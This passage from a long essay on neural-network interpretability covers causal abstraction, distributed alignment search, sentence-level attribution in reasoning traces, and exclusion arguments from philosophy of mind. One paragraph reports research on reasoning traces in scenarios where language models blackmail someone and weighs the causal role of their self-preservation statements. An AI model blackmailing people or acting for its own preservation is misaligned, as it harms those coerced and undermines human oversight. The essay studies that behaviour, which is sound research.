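McDonald replies that the scarlet–cyan variable fails because it omits possibilities that the claim presupposes. A variable should have a value for every relevant possibility, and those values should exclude one another. The two-valued variable is complete and proportional if the chip comes from a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint. If the chip could be any colour, the variable is incomplete and "red or not red" is the better choice. McDonald also holds that a variable should cover a single type of property,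 such as the colour of the chip. This requirement is narrower than the one Franklin-Hall attacks, and it gives no reason to add food or tickling as values.

The reply makes the right description depend on which possibilities count as relevant. Critics of proportionality point out that people readily agree that drinking hemlock killed Socrates, although eating it would have killed him too. Two of them, McDonnell and Weslake, infer from this that such judgements don't depend on unstated alternatives. McDonald answers that listeners fill in the same alternative, that Socrates drank no hemlock, because they assume the speaker is being informative and relevant.

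McDonald's proposal doesn't settle which possibilities are relevant, so part of Franklin-Hall's problem remains. But researchers can at least state which ones they treated as relevant. For example, they could write, "On these prompts, any value above 2 produced 'Paris', and values between 0 and 2 produced 'Rome'." This shows both how specific the claim is and the evidence for it.

### Tokens, sentences and reasoning steps

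Many language models write out a chain of thought before they answer. Each token becomes part of the input to later forward passes, so the model's output can also be a cause. For example, an earlier sentence can cause a later one. But tokens are parts of sentences, and sentences are parts of reasoning steps, so a ranking of causes that includes both a sentence and one of its words counts the word twice.

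In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) chose the sentence as their unit. Sentences are more coherent than tokens and often match the steps a language model identifies when it divides up a chain of thought, while paragraphs are more likely to mix several steps. They studied the reasoning model DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B on ten maths problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect chain, and the chains averaged 144 sentences.

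Their main method compares two sets of 100 continuations. In one set, the chain up to and including a sentence stays fixed and the model writes the rest. In the other, the model also rewrites that sentence. They use a separate model to measure similarity in meaning, keep only the rewrites that differ enough from the original, and calculate the KL divergence between the distributions of final answers in the two sets.

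Filtering by meaning determines how specific the cause is. It treats a paraphrase as the same value of the variable, which is proportional if the wording makes no difference. Changing the value to "a sentence with another meaning" is an ambiguous intervention, because many sentences fit that description. The method handles this by averaging over what the model tends to write instead, so the result is specific to that model and its sampling settings.

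Sentences that set out a plan or express uncertainty, including those that reconsider an earlier step, had more influence by this measure than sentences that recall facts or do calculations. An older method interrupts the model before and after a sentence, forces it to answer immediately, and compares the answers. Calculations mattered most by that measure. Bogdan and colleagues point out that forcing an answer undervalues an early sentence if the answer also depends on something the model always writes later.

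In one problem, for example, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first heads towards 20 by counting four binary digits for each 6. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three. In the thirteenth sentence, the model starts converting the number to decimal, and the share of continuations that reach 19 rises sharply. Forcing an answer at that point doesn't reveal the sentence's importance, because the model hasn't done the conversion yet.

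Bogdan and colleagues also found that some attention heads concentrated on a few earlier sentences, often those that planned, checked or expressed uncertainty. Ablating these heads lowered accuracy more than ablating randomly chosen ones. In another experiment, they blocked all attention to one sentence and measured the change in the model's predictions for each later sentence. The results correlated with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 chains, but the average correlation was only 0.20. The two methods measure slightly different things, since blocking attention aims to capture direct effects and resampling includes indirect ones. Blocking attention also puts the model in an unusual state, so the modest agreement is only limited support for the findings.

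A sentence at one position may still be too specific a cause if the model can express the same idea later. Macar and colleagues therefore also measured what happens when a sentence's content is missing from the rest of the chain. In scenarios where models blackmail someone, the first measure gave fairly similar scores to all types of sentence. When the content was completely absent, planning sentences had a larger effect than other types, and statements about self-preservation had almost none, with a KL divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. "This sentence caused the blackmail" and "this idea caused the blackmail" are claims about different variables. The second is harder to test because chains in which an idea never returns may also differ from the others in other ways.

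Du and colleagues split the chain at each blank line. They measure a step's "advantage", which is the probability of the original final answer after the step minus the probability before it. In one geometry problem, a step about a possible error in the setup left the probability unchanged, while a similar-looking step about the position of a point raised it from about 52% to 94%. Unlike a divergence, an advantage shows whether a step made the answer more or less likely. But it compares the step with what the model would typically write at that point, so a step that the answer logically requires can have an advantage of zero if the model nearly always writes it. An advantage of zero therefore doesn't support the claim that the answer would have been the same without the step.

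Blank lines are easy to find, but they reflect layout as much as reasoning. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) defines a larger unit, the sub-thought, which must be self-contained and complete and must contain an answer. Sub-thoughts suit a study of how a model moves from one proposed answer to the next. They would be too large to isolate the thirteenth sentence in the binary-digits problem, which contained no answer but mattered because of the calculation it started.

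Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured the model's answer probabilities at the end of each step. They found that a model often settles on its answer within a single step, well before it stops reasoning, and that later steps don't change that answer's probability. A step is a suitable unit for locating that moment. But if the earlier steps that led up to it don't affect the answer probabilities immediately, this method could underestimate their importance, as forced answers do.

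Reading the text is a poor way to decide which steps matter, whatever the unit. When Du and colleagues asked language models to pick out the steps that changed the probability of the answer by more than 0.1, even the best model scored far below the limit set by measurement noise. Models trained for the task did better on chains that ended in a wrong answer but still did poorly on chains that ended in a correct one. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) found that activations carry more information than tokens about which steps are important, even before the model has written the later steps.

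## Matching high-level variables to separate groups of activations

A researcher might claim that a network judges two pairs of objects by comparing the objects in each pair and then checking whether the two comparisons agree. The network may not store either comparison as a single number that can be set directly. The researcher has to say which activations stand for each comparison and show that changing them affects the output as the claim predicts. Causal abstraction is a theory of what matching comparisons to activations in this way requires. It relates a detailed causal model to a simpler one that correctly predicts the effects of matching interventions on the detailed one.

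### When two causal models agree

Let L be the detailed, low-level model, such as a network, and let H be the simpler, high-level one. Two functions connect them. The function τ converts a full set of values for L's variables into a full set for H's, and ω converts interventions on L into interventions on H. Geiger, Harding and Icard call H an exact transformation of L if this equation holds for every intervention i that ω converts:

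τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Run(L_i) is the set of values that the variables of the network L take under the intervention i. Converting these values to high-level values must give the same result as converting the intervention and running the high-level model with it.

The two functions can leave out some low-level states and interventions, but every high-level state and intervention must have a low-level counterpart. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also require ω to preserve order, which means that if one intervention on L includes everything in another, the same must be true of their counterparts on H.

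If we intervene only on the inputs, the equation tests little more than whether both models give the same answers, and many different algorithms can produce the same answers. Intervening on internal variables is a harder test because the results also depend on how the network reaches its answers.

### Why each variable needs its own activations

Constructive abstraction is a special case of exact transformation. The researcher divides the low-level variables into non-overlapping groups called cells. Each high-level variable X gets one cell, Π_X, and a function, π_X, that computes X's value from the values in that cell. Low-level variables that correspond to nothing in H go into a leftover cell.

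The cells of different high-level variables must not overlap, because otherwise it may be impossible to set the variables independently. Suppose the variable P has the cell {U, V} and Q has the cell {V, W}, and each variable is "on" when its units are all 1 and "off" when they are all 0. Nobody can set P to "on" and Q to "off", because V would have to be both 1 and 0. If a researcher sets them one after the other, the result depends on the order, because V ends up at 0 if Q is set last and at 1 if P is set last.

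When the cells are separate, the high-level variables can take any combination of values. For each value, the researcher chooses a setting of the cell that π_X converts into that value. These choices can't conflict because no unit belongs to two cells, so the high-level variables satisfy Woodward's independent fixability. For interventions in general, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues likewise require that the order of two interventions on different variables doesn't matter and that a second intervention on the same variable replaces the first.

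This argument assumes that the low-level variables are themselves distinct. If they include two heads' outputs and a third variable defined as their sum, a researcher could put the two outputs in one cell and the sum in another. The cells would not overlap, but some combinations of their values would still be impossible, as in the causal models with constraints described earlier.

According to Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, any division into cells amounts to three operations: dropping the variables in the leftover cell, merging each remaining cell into one variable, and then merging some of that variable's values. The last operation determines how specific the variable is, so proportionality matters there.

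### A network that compares two pairs

The small equality network from the first section is a complete example. Its inputs are x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1, and its first hidden layer has four units:

H₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), H₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

H₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), H₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

Let a be H₁ + H₂ and b be H₃ + H₄. The second hidden layer computes max(0, a − b), max(0, b − a), a and b. The output adds the first two and subtracts 0.99 times each of the others:

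Y = max(0, |a − b| − 0.99a − 0.99b)

The network answers "agree" if Y is 0 and "disagree" if Y is positive.

The high-level model has a variable B₁ for whether the first two inputs are equal, B₂ for whether the last two are, and C for whether B₁ and B₂ have the same value. B₁ gets the cell {H₁, H₂}, B₂ gets {H₃, H₄}, and C gets {Y}. Each input has its own cell, and the second hidden layer goes into the leftover cell.

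On the input (1, 0, 1, 0), both pairs are unequal, so the comparisons agree. The table shows this run and two interventions that make H₁ and H₂ equal. The high-level model predicts "disagree" after either intervention, because the first pair now counts as equal and the second doesn't.

| Run on (1, 0, 1, 0) | H₁ to H₄ | a and b | Y | Network's answer | High-level prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
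| No intervention | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 and 1 | 0 | Agree | Agree |
| First pair of units set to (0, 0) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 and 1 | 0.01 | Disagree | Disagree |
| First pair of units set to (1, 1) | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 2 and 1 | 0 | Agree | Disagree |

The prediction is right for (0, 0) and wrong for (1, 1). Equal inputs always give (0, 0), and no input makes both units positive. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that B₁'s function checks whether the two units are equal, but add that constructive abstraction covers only values that the network reaches on actual inputs. B₁'s function therefore has to be undefined for (1, 1). With that restriction the match is exact, but it doesn't predict what happens when a researcher forces the network into a state that no input produces.

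The last two weights in the formula for Y should be −0.99, although at least one text version of Geiger, Harding and Icard's paper gives them as +0.99. With positive weights, Y would be 1.98 on the input (1, 0, 1, 0), and the network would wrongly output "disagree" even without an intervention. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues subtract both terms in their larger version of the network, which confirms the minus signs.

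### Redrawing the variables before grouping them

Geiger, Harding and Icard built the equality network by hand so that each comparison would have its own units. Training rarely produces this separation, and a single neuron often contributes to several high-level variables. A researcher can deal with this by first replacing the low-level variables with a new set that carries exactly the same information. This step, called translation, requires a reversible function. The researcher then groups the new variables into cells.

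Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example with two hidden units. The network has two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and it should answer "true" only if both are true. Its hidden units are the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. It gets all four inputs right.

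Suppose the high-level model has one variable for each input, and the researcher assigns the first variable to h₁ and the second to h₂. On the input (0, 1), h₁ is −0.34 and h₂ is 0.94, and the network outputs "false". Changing the first variable to "true" should change the output to "true". The researcher patches in h₁ from a run on (1, 1), where it is 0.60. The sum is then only 1.54, so the output is still "false". The patch fails because both hidden units depend on both inputs.

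Rotating the hidden units back gives two new variables:

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ = x₁

y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ = x₂

Now the researcher sets y₁ to 1, leaves y₂ at 1, and converts the result back into hidden units. This gives h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28, which add up to 1.88, and the network outputs "true" as predicted. Each high-level variable has its own cell, even though each cell involves both neurons.

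Other translations are less natural. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a different circuit for the equality task. One of its variables, D₁, is 1 if the first two inputs are equal. Another, D₂, is computed directly from all four inputs and indicates whether the comparisons agree. The output copies D₂, and D₁ is not used.

To translate this circuit, let B₁ be D₁, and let B₂ be 1 when D₁ and D₂ have the same value. In a normal run, B₂ is then 1 exactly when the last two inputs are equal, and the output is 1 exactly when B₁ and B₂ have the same value. The translated circuit is therefore the high-level model from the previous example, in which the output depends on B₁. But to set B₁ to 1 in the original circuit, the researcher has to set D₁ to 1 and also replace D₂'s mechanism with one that depends only on the last two inputs. It seems odd to say that the original circuit compares the first two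 inputs and then uses the result, because its output doesn't depend on D₁. Whether the claim is acceptable depends on which translations researchers allow.

### Distributed alignment search

In the 20-degree example, the right rotation is easy to find because the weights show it. For a trained network, Geiger, Wu and colleagues search for a rotation with distributed alignment search (DAS), the method that did best in the RAVEL tests. With one high-level variable, it works like this:

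1. The researcher chooses a layer and decides how many dimensions the variable should occupy.
2. The method runs the network on a base input and a source input, and multiplies both activations by a rotation matrix, R.
3. It replaces the variable's dimensions in the rotated base activation with those from the source, rotates the result back, and lets the network finish the run.
4. It makes the matching replacement in the high-level model and compares the two outputs.
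5. It adjusts R by gradient descent to make the outputs more alike, while the network's weights stay fixed.

The third step computes

h_new = R⁻¹(P₀Rh_base + P₁Rh_source),

where P₁ keeps the variable's dimensions and sets the rest to zero, and P₀ does the opposite. With several variables, each gets its own dimensions and can have its own source input. A rotation keeps right angles, so these groups of dimensions, or subspaces, are at right angles in the original activation too.

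As in MIB, the score is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of interventions for which the two outputs match. At 100%, the high-level model correctly predicts the result of every intervention in the test.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on the equality task, using a random vector for each object. They tested three high-level models. The first computes both comparisons, as in the example above. The second computes only the first comparison and leaves everything else to the final step. The third just copies the first object. All three solve the task perfectly, so normal runs can't distinguish between them. The table gives percentage accuracies for DAS, using eight dimensions per variable on a network with 16 neurons per layer, and for a brute-force search over groups of whole neurons.

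| Variables in the high-level model | DAS, layer 1 | DAS, layer 2 | DAS, layer 3 | Groups of neurons, layer 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons | 100 | 57 | 50 | 60 |
| First comparison only | 90 | 56 | 50 | 64 |
| Identity of the first object | 52 | 53 | 51 | 50 |

Chance is about 50%, so the first layer clearly contains the comparisons, but the search could not find them in any arrangement of separate neurons. These scores are the best of three attempts and were measured on the data used to train DAS, so they are somewhat inflated. A low score can also mean that the search failed. A network that matches the model with both comparisons should also match the model with only the first, so the 90% probably reflects an imperfect search.

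They also tested whether the subspace for the first comparison stored the objects themselves. They used a second rotation to try to isolate the identity of the first object, but this reached only 51%. The network seems to represent "these two are equal" without keeping the two objects in the same subspace.

The same check gave a different result for BERT, an older language model, which had been trained to judge whether one sentence implies another. The sentences in each pair differed by one word, as in "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". One high-level variable was whether the first word entails the second, and another was whether the sentences contained a negation. In layer 9, DAS reached 100% accuracy with 256 dimensions for each variable. But a second rotation could split the entailment subspace into one part for each word's identity, with up to 98%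 accuracy, so the subspace that seemed to represent entailment actually represented the two words. The meanings of "taxi" and "car" determine whether one entails the other, so a list of causes that included both words and the entailment between them would count the same thing twice.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues later extended the method in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) with Boundless DAS, which removes the need to try different numbers of dimensions. It learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each rotated dimension, and the weight sets how much of that dimension's value comes from the source run. They applied it to the language model Alpaca on a task where the correct answer depends on whether a price lies between two numbers. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) uses DAS to look for number variables and measures accuracy on interventions not used in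 the search. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) allows other reversible functions in place of a rotation and reserves a subspace for activity that doesn't affect behaviour.

### How any algorithm can match any network

A search that can try many maps might find one that works by accident. Geiger, Wu and colleagues checked for this by running DAS on untrained networks with random weights. Accuracy stayed at chance in small networks, but rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. They took these results as evidence that DAS can't create entirely new behaviour out of random structure, but the rise in accuracy also showed that the search can exploit random structure in a large enough network.

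Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the problem becomes total if the map can be any reversible function instead of a rotation. Under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that a list could include them all, even if the list never ends. This is true of texts.
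2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, for each possible answer, some activation vector would make the network give that answer.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are reasonable. They show that the second is almost certain to hold for a transformer with random initial weights, if activations have unlimited precision. They admit that the third can fail when the vocabulary is large, although language models seem able to produce nearly all their tokens in practice.

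The proof relies on the freedom to rename activations. There are far more real numbers than inputs, so a map can rename a layer's activations so that each new coordinate alone identifies the whole input. Each coordinate is then enough to work out the value of any variable in the algorithm. The renaming doesn't affect normal runs, because the map converts the new coordinates back into the original activations.

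Suppose a layer has two new coordinates, and the researcher assigns the first to a variable in the algorithm. The base input gives (p₁, p₂) and the source input gives (q₁, q₂). Patching the first coordinate gives (q₁, p₂), a combination that no normal run produces, so the map can convert it into any activation vector that isn't already in use. Together, q₁ and p₂ determine the algorithm's output after the same intervention. The third assumption guarantees that some activation vector makes the network produce that output, and in the proof, the map converts (q₁, p₂) into such a vector. Doing this for every new combination produces a perfect match.

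In this construction, the map carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to be able to give each answer. The high-level variables still pass the test for distinctness, because they have separate cells and a researcher can set them in any combination. Passing the test shows that the variables could be cause and effect, but not that the network computes anything like them.

A real computer stores numbers with limited precision, so the proof doesn't strictly apply to it, but Sutter and colleagues' experiments show that the problem also arises in practice. They compared maps that use neurons as they are, linear maps like those in DAS, and non-linear maps made from a reversible neural network. On the equality task, linear maps closely matched the two models that include comparisons in the network's early layers, but matched them much less well in the third, as in the original study. Non-linear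 maps matched them almost perfectly in every layer. Even on an untrained network, the most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy.

They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on completing a sentence with the right person's name. Their algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names appear in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. Of the models they highlight, only the two larger ones, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. Non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with the smaller ones too, and reached 100% on untrained models of every size. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover the models that couldn't. This makes the result more worrying, because maps found by ordinary training supplied an ability the network lacked.

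The algorithm that copies the first object stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, although the theorem implies that a perfect map exists. Further tests suggested that the network kept the first object's identity but that the reversible network was too weak to use it. Geiger, Harding and Icard's emphasis on how hard it was to learn the necessary maps is fair for this algorithm, but training produced near-perfect maps for the other two algorithms and for the names.

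### Two explanations that both fit

Even with simpler maps, a match may not be unique. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) found that several algorithms can match the same network and that one algorithm can match different subspaces of it. A perfect score for a subspace therefore doesn't show that the variable is located only there.

Suppose every prompt in an experiment mentions the same city twice. Unit U represents the first mention and unit V represents the second, each with a value of 2 for Paris and 5 for Tokyo. The output equals U, and nothing uses V. On these prompts, "the output depends on the first mention" and "the output depends on the second mention" fit every normal run equally well, and a classifier could predict the city from either unit. But the two mentions are distinct variables, since a prompt could mention two different cities.

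Patching the units one at a time shows which one affects the output. In a run on Paris, both units are 2. Overwriting U with 5 changes the output to 5, while overwriting V leaves it at 2.

Patching directions is less decisive. One direction is U alone, (1, 0), and another weights the units equally, (0.71, 0.71). Replacing the Paris run's reading along (1, 0) with a Tokyo run's gives (5, 2), and doing the same along (0.71, 0.71) gives (5, 5). The output is 5 in both cases, so both directions have 100% accuracy. No other direction gives exactly 5. DAS could return either of these two. If it returned the second, a researcher might report that the network combines both mentions, even though V has no effect on the output and the patch works only because it also changes U.

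A prompt that mentions Paris first and Tokyo second, with activation (2, 5), would reveal the mistake, unlike more prompts of the earlier kind, even ones that mention new cities. Patching along (1, 0) from this prompt into the run on Paris leaves the output at 2, as it should if only the first mention matters. Patching along (0.71, 0.71) gives (3.5, 3.5), so the output is 3.5, which stands for neither city. Directions that mix active and inactive units can also cause patching illusions, which need separate tests.

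### Linear maps and generalisation

Sutter and colleagues suggest using only linear maps when there is reason to think the network represents the variable linearly. Their results give this some support. The Pythia model with 410 million parameters began to learn the name task after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers matched the algorithm almost perfectly from the start, but the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability. Still, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues say that the pattern makes them lean towards linear representations, but that they can't formally justify that preference.

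Geiger, Harding and Icard add that linear information is plausibly easy for later parts of a network to read. When they wrote, they knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly, although researchers had found non-linear representations in small recurrent networks. Sutter and colleagues classify some language model features as non-linear, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. Geiger, Harding and Icard treat such features as linear but multidimensional. The disagreement is partly about what "linear" means, because a linear map can isolate the plane that contains the circle, but the day can't be read from any single direction in that plane.

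Another option is to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers faced the same choice with probes, because a complex probe can learn the task itself. They proposed several remedies, such as testing whether the probe can memorise arbitrary labels, but Sutter and colleagues say the debate was never settled.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem but don't restrict which maps count. In their view, a network implements an algorithm if at least one map makes the two match, because a researcher can use even a contrived map to control the network, setting the algorithm's variables and getting the outputs the algorithm predicts. They think it would be hard to ask for more if the aim were to explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs for one network at one moment.

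But researchers usually want to know what the network will do on inputs they haven't tried, or after further training, and many tasks have no definite limits. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore distinguish implementing an algorithm from being well explained by it. They imagine a child who can tell whether two shapes match, whether two faces have the same expression, and whether the two comparisons agree. If the child uses the general algorithm and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should succeed when arrows replace the faces. If the child fails, the variable that seemed to represent sameness in general represented, at best, sameness among the things already tested.

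Sutter and colleagues' results fit this view. A non-linear map they trained on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with different names. By contrast, Geiger, Harding and Icard cite experiments published by Huang and others in 2025 in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would behave on altered versions of a task. An altered version of the price task, for example, could give the amounts in Turkish lira.

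Generalisation seems the most useful of these tests, because a researcher can apply it without first settling how networks represent things. But for anyone who relies on it and accepts the unrestricted definition, the bare claim that a network implements an algorithm is then very uninformative, and most of what they learn about the network comes from the evidence from new inputs.

The choice of new inputs matters as much as their number. The non-linear maps did well on new sentences with familiar names, and a less demanding study might have reported this as generalisation. Similarly, the hand-built equality network matches the high-level model perfectly on inputs of 0 and 1, but tests limited to those values would miss its failures on other inputs. On the input (1, 0, 200, 0), for example, a is 1 and b is 200, so Y is 199 − 0.99 × 201, or 0.01. The network therefore outputs "disagree", while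 the high-level model outputs "agree" because both pairs are unequal. The failure begins when one difference is more than 199 times the other.

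## Whether a high-level variable competes with the activations that realise it

In the equality network, the hidden units and the weights after them are enough to determine whether the answer is "agree" or "disagree". This casts doubt on the claim that the answer changed because the first pair became equal, since the pair's equality seems to make no further causal contribution. Philosophers have long debated the same problem about minds. If activity in someone's brain is enough to raise their arm, it isn't obvious that their decision to raise it is also a cause.

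### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim gave the best-known version of the problem as an objection to non-reductive physicalism, the view that mental properties depend on physical ones but can't be reduced to them. Philosophers call this dependence supervenience. A higher-level variable supervenes on lower-level ones if it can't change unless they change. The lower-level settings that give it a particular value are called the realisers of that value.

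Let B₁ be the high-level variable "the first pair is equal", whose value a researcher works out from the units H₁ and H₂. Kim's argument has four premises, and each has a counterpart in the network:

1. A mental property is not identical with the physical properties that realise it. In the network, "unequal" is not identical with any one setting of H₁ and H₂, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) both realise it.
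2. A mental property can't change unless physical properties change. B₁ can't change unless H₁ or H₂ does.
3. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause. The hidden units, together with the later weights, are sufficient for the answer.
4. Physical events don't regularly have two sufficient causes, as a bottle does when two rocks hit it at once. The network's answer doesn't gain another sufficient cause whenever someone describes the units as "unequal".

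Kim concludes that mental properties don't cause physical events, and the parallel conclusion is that B₁ doesn't affect the answer. *Interventionist Causal Exclusion and Non-reductive Physicalism* (Baumgartner, 2009) quotes a passage in which Kim says that "there is only one causal process here" and asks why supervenience should be a reason to attribute that process to a mental property.

### One variable with many realisers

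To test B₁, a researcher would run the network on the input (0, 0, 1, 0). The first pair is equal and the second is not, so the network answers "disagree". The researcher would then overwrite H₁ and H₂ and leave H₃ and H₄ at 1 and 0. The last two settings in the table occur only when the inputs can be larger than 1.

| H₁ and H₂ set to | Value of B₁ | Y | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | Equal | 0.01 | Disagree |
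| (1, 0) | Unequal | 0 | Agree |
| (0, 1) | Unequal | 0 | Agree |
| (50, 0) | Unequal | 0 | Agree |
| (200, 0) | Unequal | 0.01 | Disagree |

Everyone in the debate can accept that overwriting the units changes the answer. They disagree about whether doing so is also an intervention on B₁, and therefore about whether the results show that B₁ is a cause.

### Baumgartner's interventionist version

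Several philosophers hoped that Woodward's theory of causation would answer Kim, because it makes causal claims depend on experiments. Baumgartner argued that the theory leads to the same conclusion as Kim's argument. In Woodward's 2003 definition, I is an intervention variable for X with respect to Y if:

1. I causes X.
2. I can override the other causes of X.
3. I affects Y only through X.
4. I is statistically independent of every cause of Y that acts along a path that doesn't go through X.

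X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a set of variables, only if some intervention on X would change Y while all the other variables in the set stay fixed.

To change B₁, a researcher has to change H₁ or H₂. These units affect the answer, but not by causing B₁, because supervenience is not a causal relation. Whatever changes B₁ therefore also changes another cause of the answer, which breaks the fourth condition. So B₁ can't be a cause under this definition, whatever the experimental results. Leaving the units out of the causal model doesn't avoid the problem, because the fourth condition applies to all causes of the answer, including those not in the model.

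This argument makes weaker assumptions than Kim's. It assumes only that the units affect the answer, not that they are sufficient for it, and it allows an effect to have several sufficient causes. In Baumgartner's example, one neuron makes two others fire, and either of those is enough to make a fourth fire. Woodward's definition counts both middle neurons as causes because an experimenter could stimulate one while keeping the other silent. B₁ can't be separated from its units in this way.

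### Woodward's revised definition

Woodward replies, as he does in the case of a neuron's activation and whether the neuron is active, that the test holds the wrong things fixed. Researchers hold a variable constant when it might be a separate cause of the result, but a variable's realisers are not separate from it. Nobody would test the effect of total cholesterol by changing the total while keeping both HDL and LDL constant. Similarly, a drug's large-scale properties can't change while its chemistry stays the same, but nobody would conclude from this that the drug doesn't work.

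Baumgartner (2013), in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*, sets out Woodward's revision in detail. The first two conditions stay as they were, and the others become:

3. Every path from I to Y goes through X or through a variable related to X by supervenience or definition.
4. I is statistically independent of every cause of Y, except causes on paths through X or through a variable related to X by supervenience or definition.

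Woodward also changes the test for whether X is a direct cause of Y. The experimenter keeps the other variables fixed, except those related to X or Y by supervenience or definition. The experimenter may then intervene on B₁ by overwriting H₁ and H₂, as long as H₃ and H₄ stay fixed. Changing these units from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the answer from "disagree" to "agree", so B₁ is a cause of the answer.

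The revision doesn't make every supervening variable a cause. In runs where the first pair is unequal, the variable for which of its two numbers is larger also supervenes on H₁ and H₂, which are (1, 0) if the first number is larger by 1 and (0, 1) if the second is. Switching between (1, 0) and (0, 1) doesn't change the answer, so for these inputs the variable is not a cause, even though its realisers are.

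### Whether experiments can reveal an idle variable

Baumgartner replies that no experiment could support the revised definition's conclusion over the alternative. Suppose one causal model has arrows to the answer from both B₁ and the units, while another has arrows only from the units, so that B₁ has no effect on the answer. The models differ only in what they predict would happen if B₁ changed while the units stayed the same, which is impossible. They therefore predict the same result for every possible experiment, yet B₁ always counts as a cause under the revised definition.

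Baumgartner sees two ways to defend this preference. One is to assume that idle variables of this kind don't exist, which is what critics of mental causation deny. The other is to treat the extra arrow as a convention for drawing causal models. But a convention of drawing as few arrows as possible would fit the evidence equally well and would leave the arrow out. Woodward responds that if no possible intervention distinguishes the two models, they represent the same causal structure.

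Under the revised definition, a supervening variable also has very little independence from its realisers. Baumgartner shows that it directly influences only the first effect outside them, and after that its influence coincides with theirs. In the equality network, B₁ affects the second hidden layer, which affects the answer. If a researcher holds the second layer fixed, neither B₁ nor its units make any difference to the answer.

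Baumgartner also rejects the comparison with cholesterol. Total cholesterol is just the sum of its parts, so any effect it has is due to them, and the parts can't compete with it. Some non-reductive physicalists make the stronger claim that mental properties have causal powers of their own. If that were true, physical realisers might be separate causes that an experiment needs to rule out. The drug example fails for a similar reason, because researchers assume that a drug's large-scale properties work through its chemistry.

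B₁ is more like total cholesterol than like a mental property with its own causal powers, because in constructive abstraction "unequal" is just a less detailed description of how the units are set. So by Baumgartner's own reasoning, the units can't confound a test of B₁. If the claim that B₁ affects the answer means that the units affect it by being equal or unequal, the exclusion argument gives no good reason to deny that claim. The argument does count against saying that B₁ adds something to what the units contribute, since no experiment could support this.

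### Keeping a variable and its realisers in separate models

According to Baumgartner, Eronen's objection to models that contain both a variable and its realisers rests on the causal Markov condition, a standard assumption in causal modelling. The condition implies that, in a model that includes all the relevant common causes, two variables are statistically independent if neither causes the other and they have no common cause. B₁ and its units break this rule because they are statistically dependent even though neither causes the other. Eronen's solution is to leave out the realisers, which here means testing B₁ in a model that contains only B₁ and the answer.

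Baumgartner replies that Woodward's original definition still rules out the intervention, since it also covers causes outside the model. Restricting the definition to variables in the chosen model would fix this, but it would also count some variables as causes when they are not. Suppose the language of a prompt affects a head, which affects a neuron that has no influence on the answer. The language also affects the answer by another route. In a model with only the head, the neuron and the answer, changes in the head would count as interventions on the neuron. The answer would change along with the neuron, so the neuron would wrongly count as a cause.

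Weslake's definition in *Exclusion Excluded* (2024) avoids this problem by requiring an intervention on X with respect to Y to meet the conditions in every acceptable model that contains the intervention, X and Y. In the example, one of these models also includes the language of the prompt and the other route, which shows that the neuron is not responsible. But no acceptable model contains both B₁ and its units, because they fail independent fixability. The units therefore can't count as a confounding cause in any model used to test B₁.

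Weslake defends this definition by arguing that a variable should count as a possible confounder only if someone could change it independently. This seems better than making a special exception for supervenience, because it follows from the purpose of controlling for a variable. But it doesn't resolve the worry that B₁ might be idle, since the definition rules out the test needed to check this.

Also in 2024, Gebharter and Sekatskaya, in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, argued that exclusion returns even if every model satisfies independent fixability. Their argument, applied to B₁, has four steps:

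1. Suppose B₁ causes the answer in an acceptable model. Replacing B₁ with its realisers gives another acceptable model, in which the realisers cause the answer.
2. If B₁ causes the answer, some intervention variable causes B₁. Replacing B₁ with its realisers again shows that the same variable causes the realisers too.
3. The intervention therefore reaches the answer by two paths, one through B₁ and one through the realisers.
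4. The definition of an intervention forbids the second path, so B₁ can't be a cause after all.

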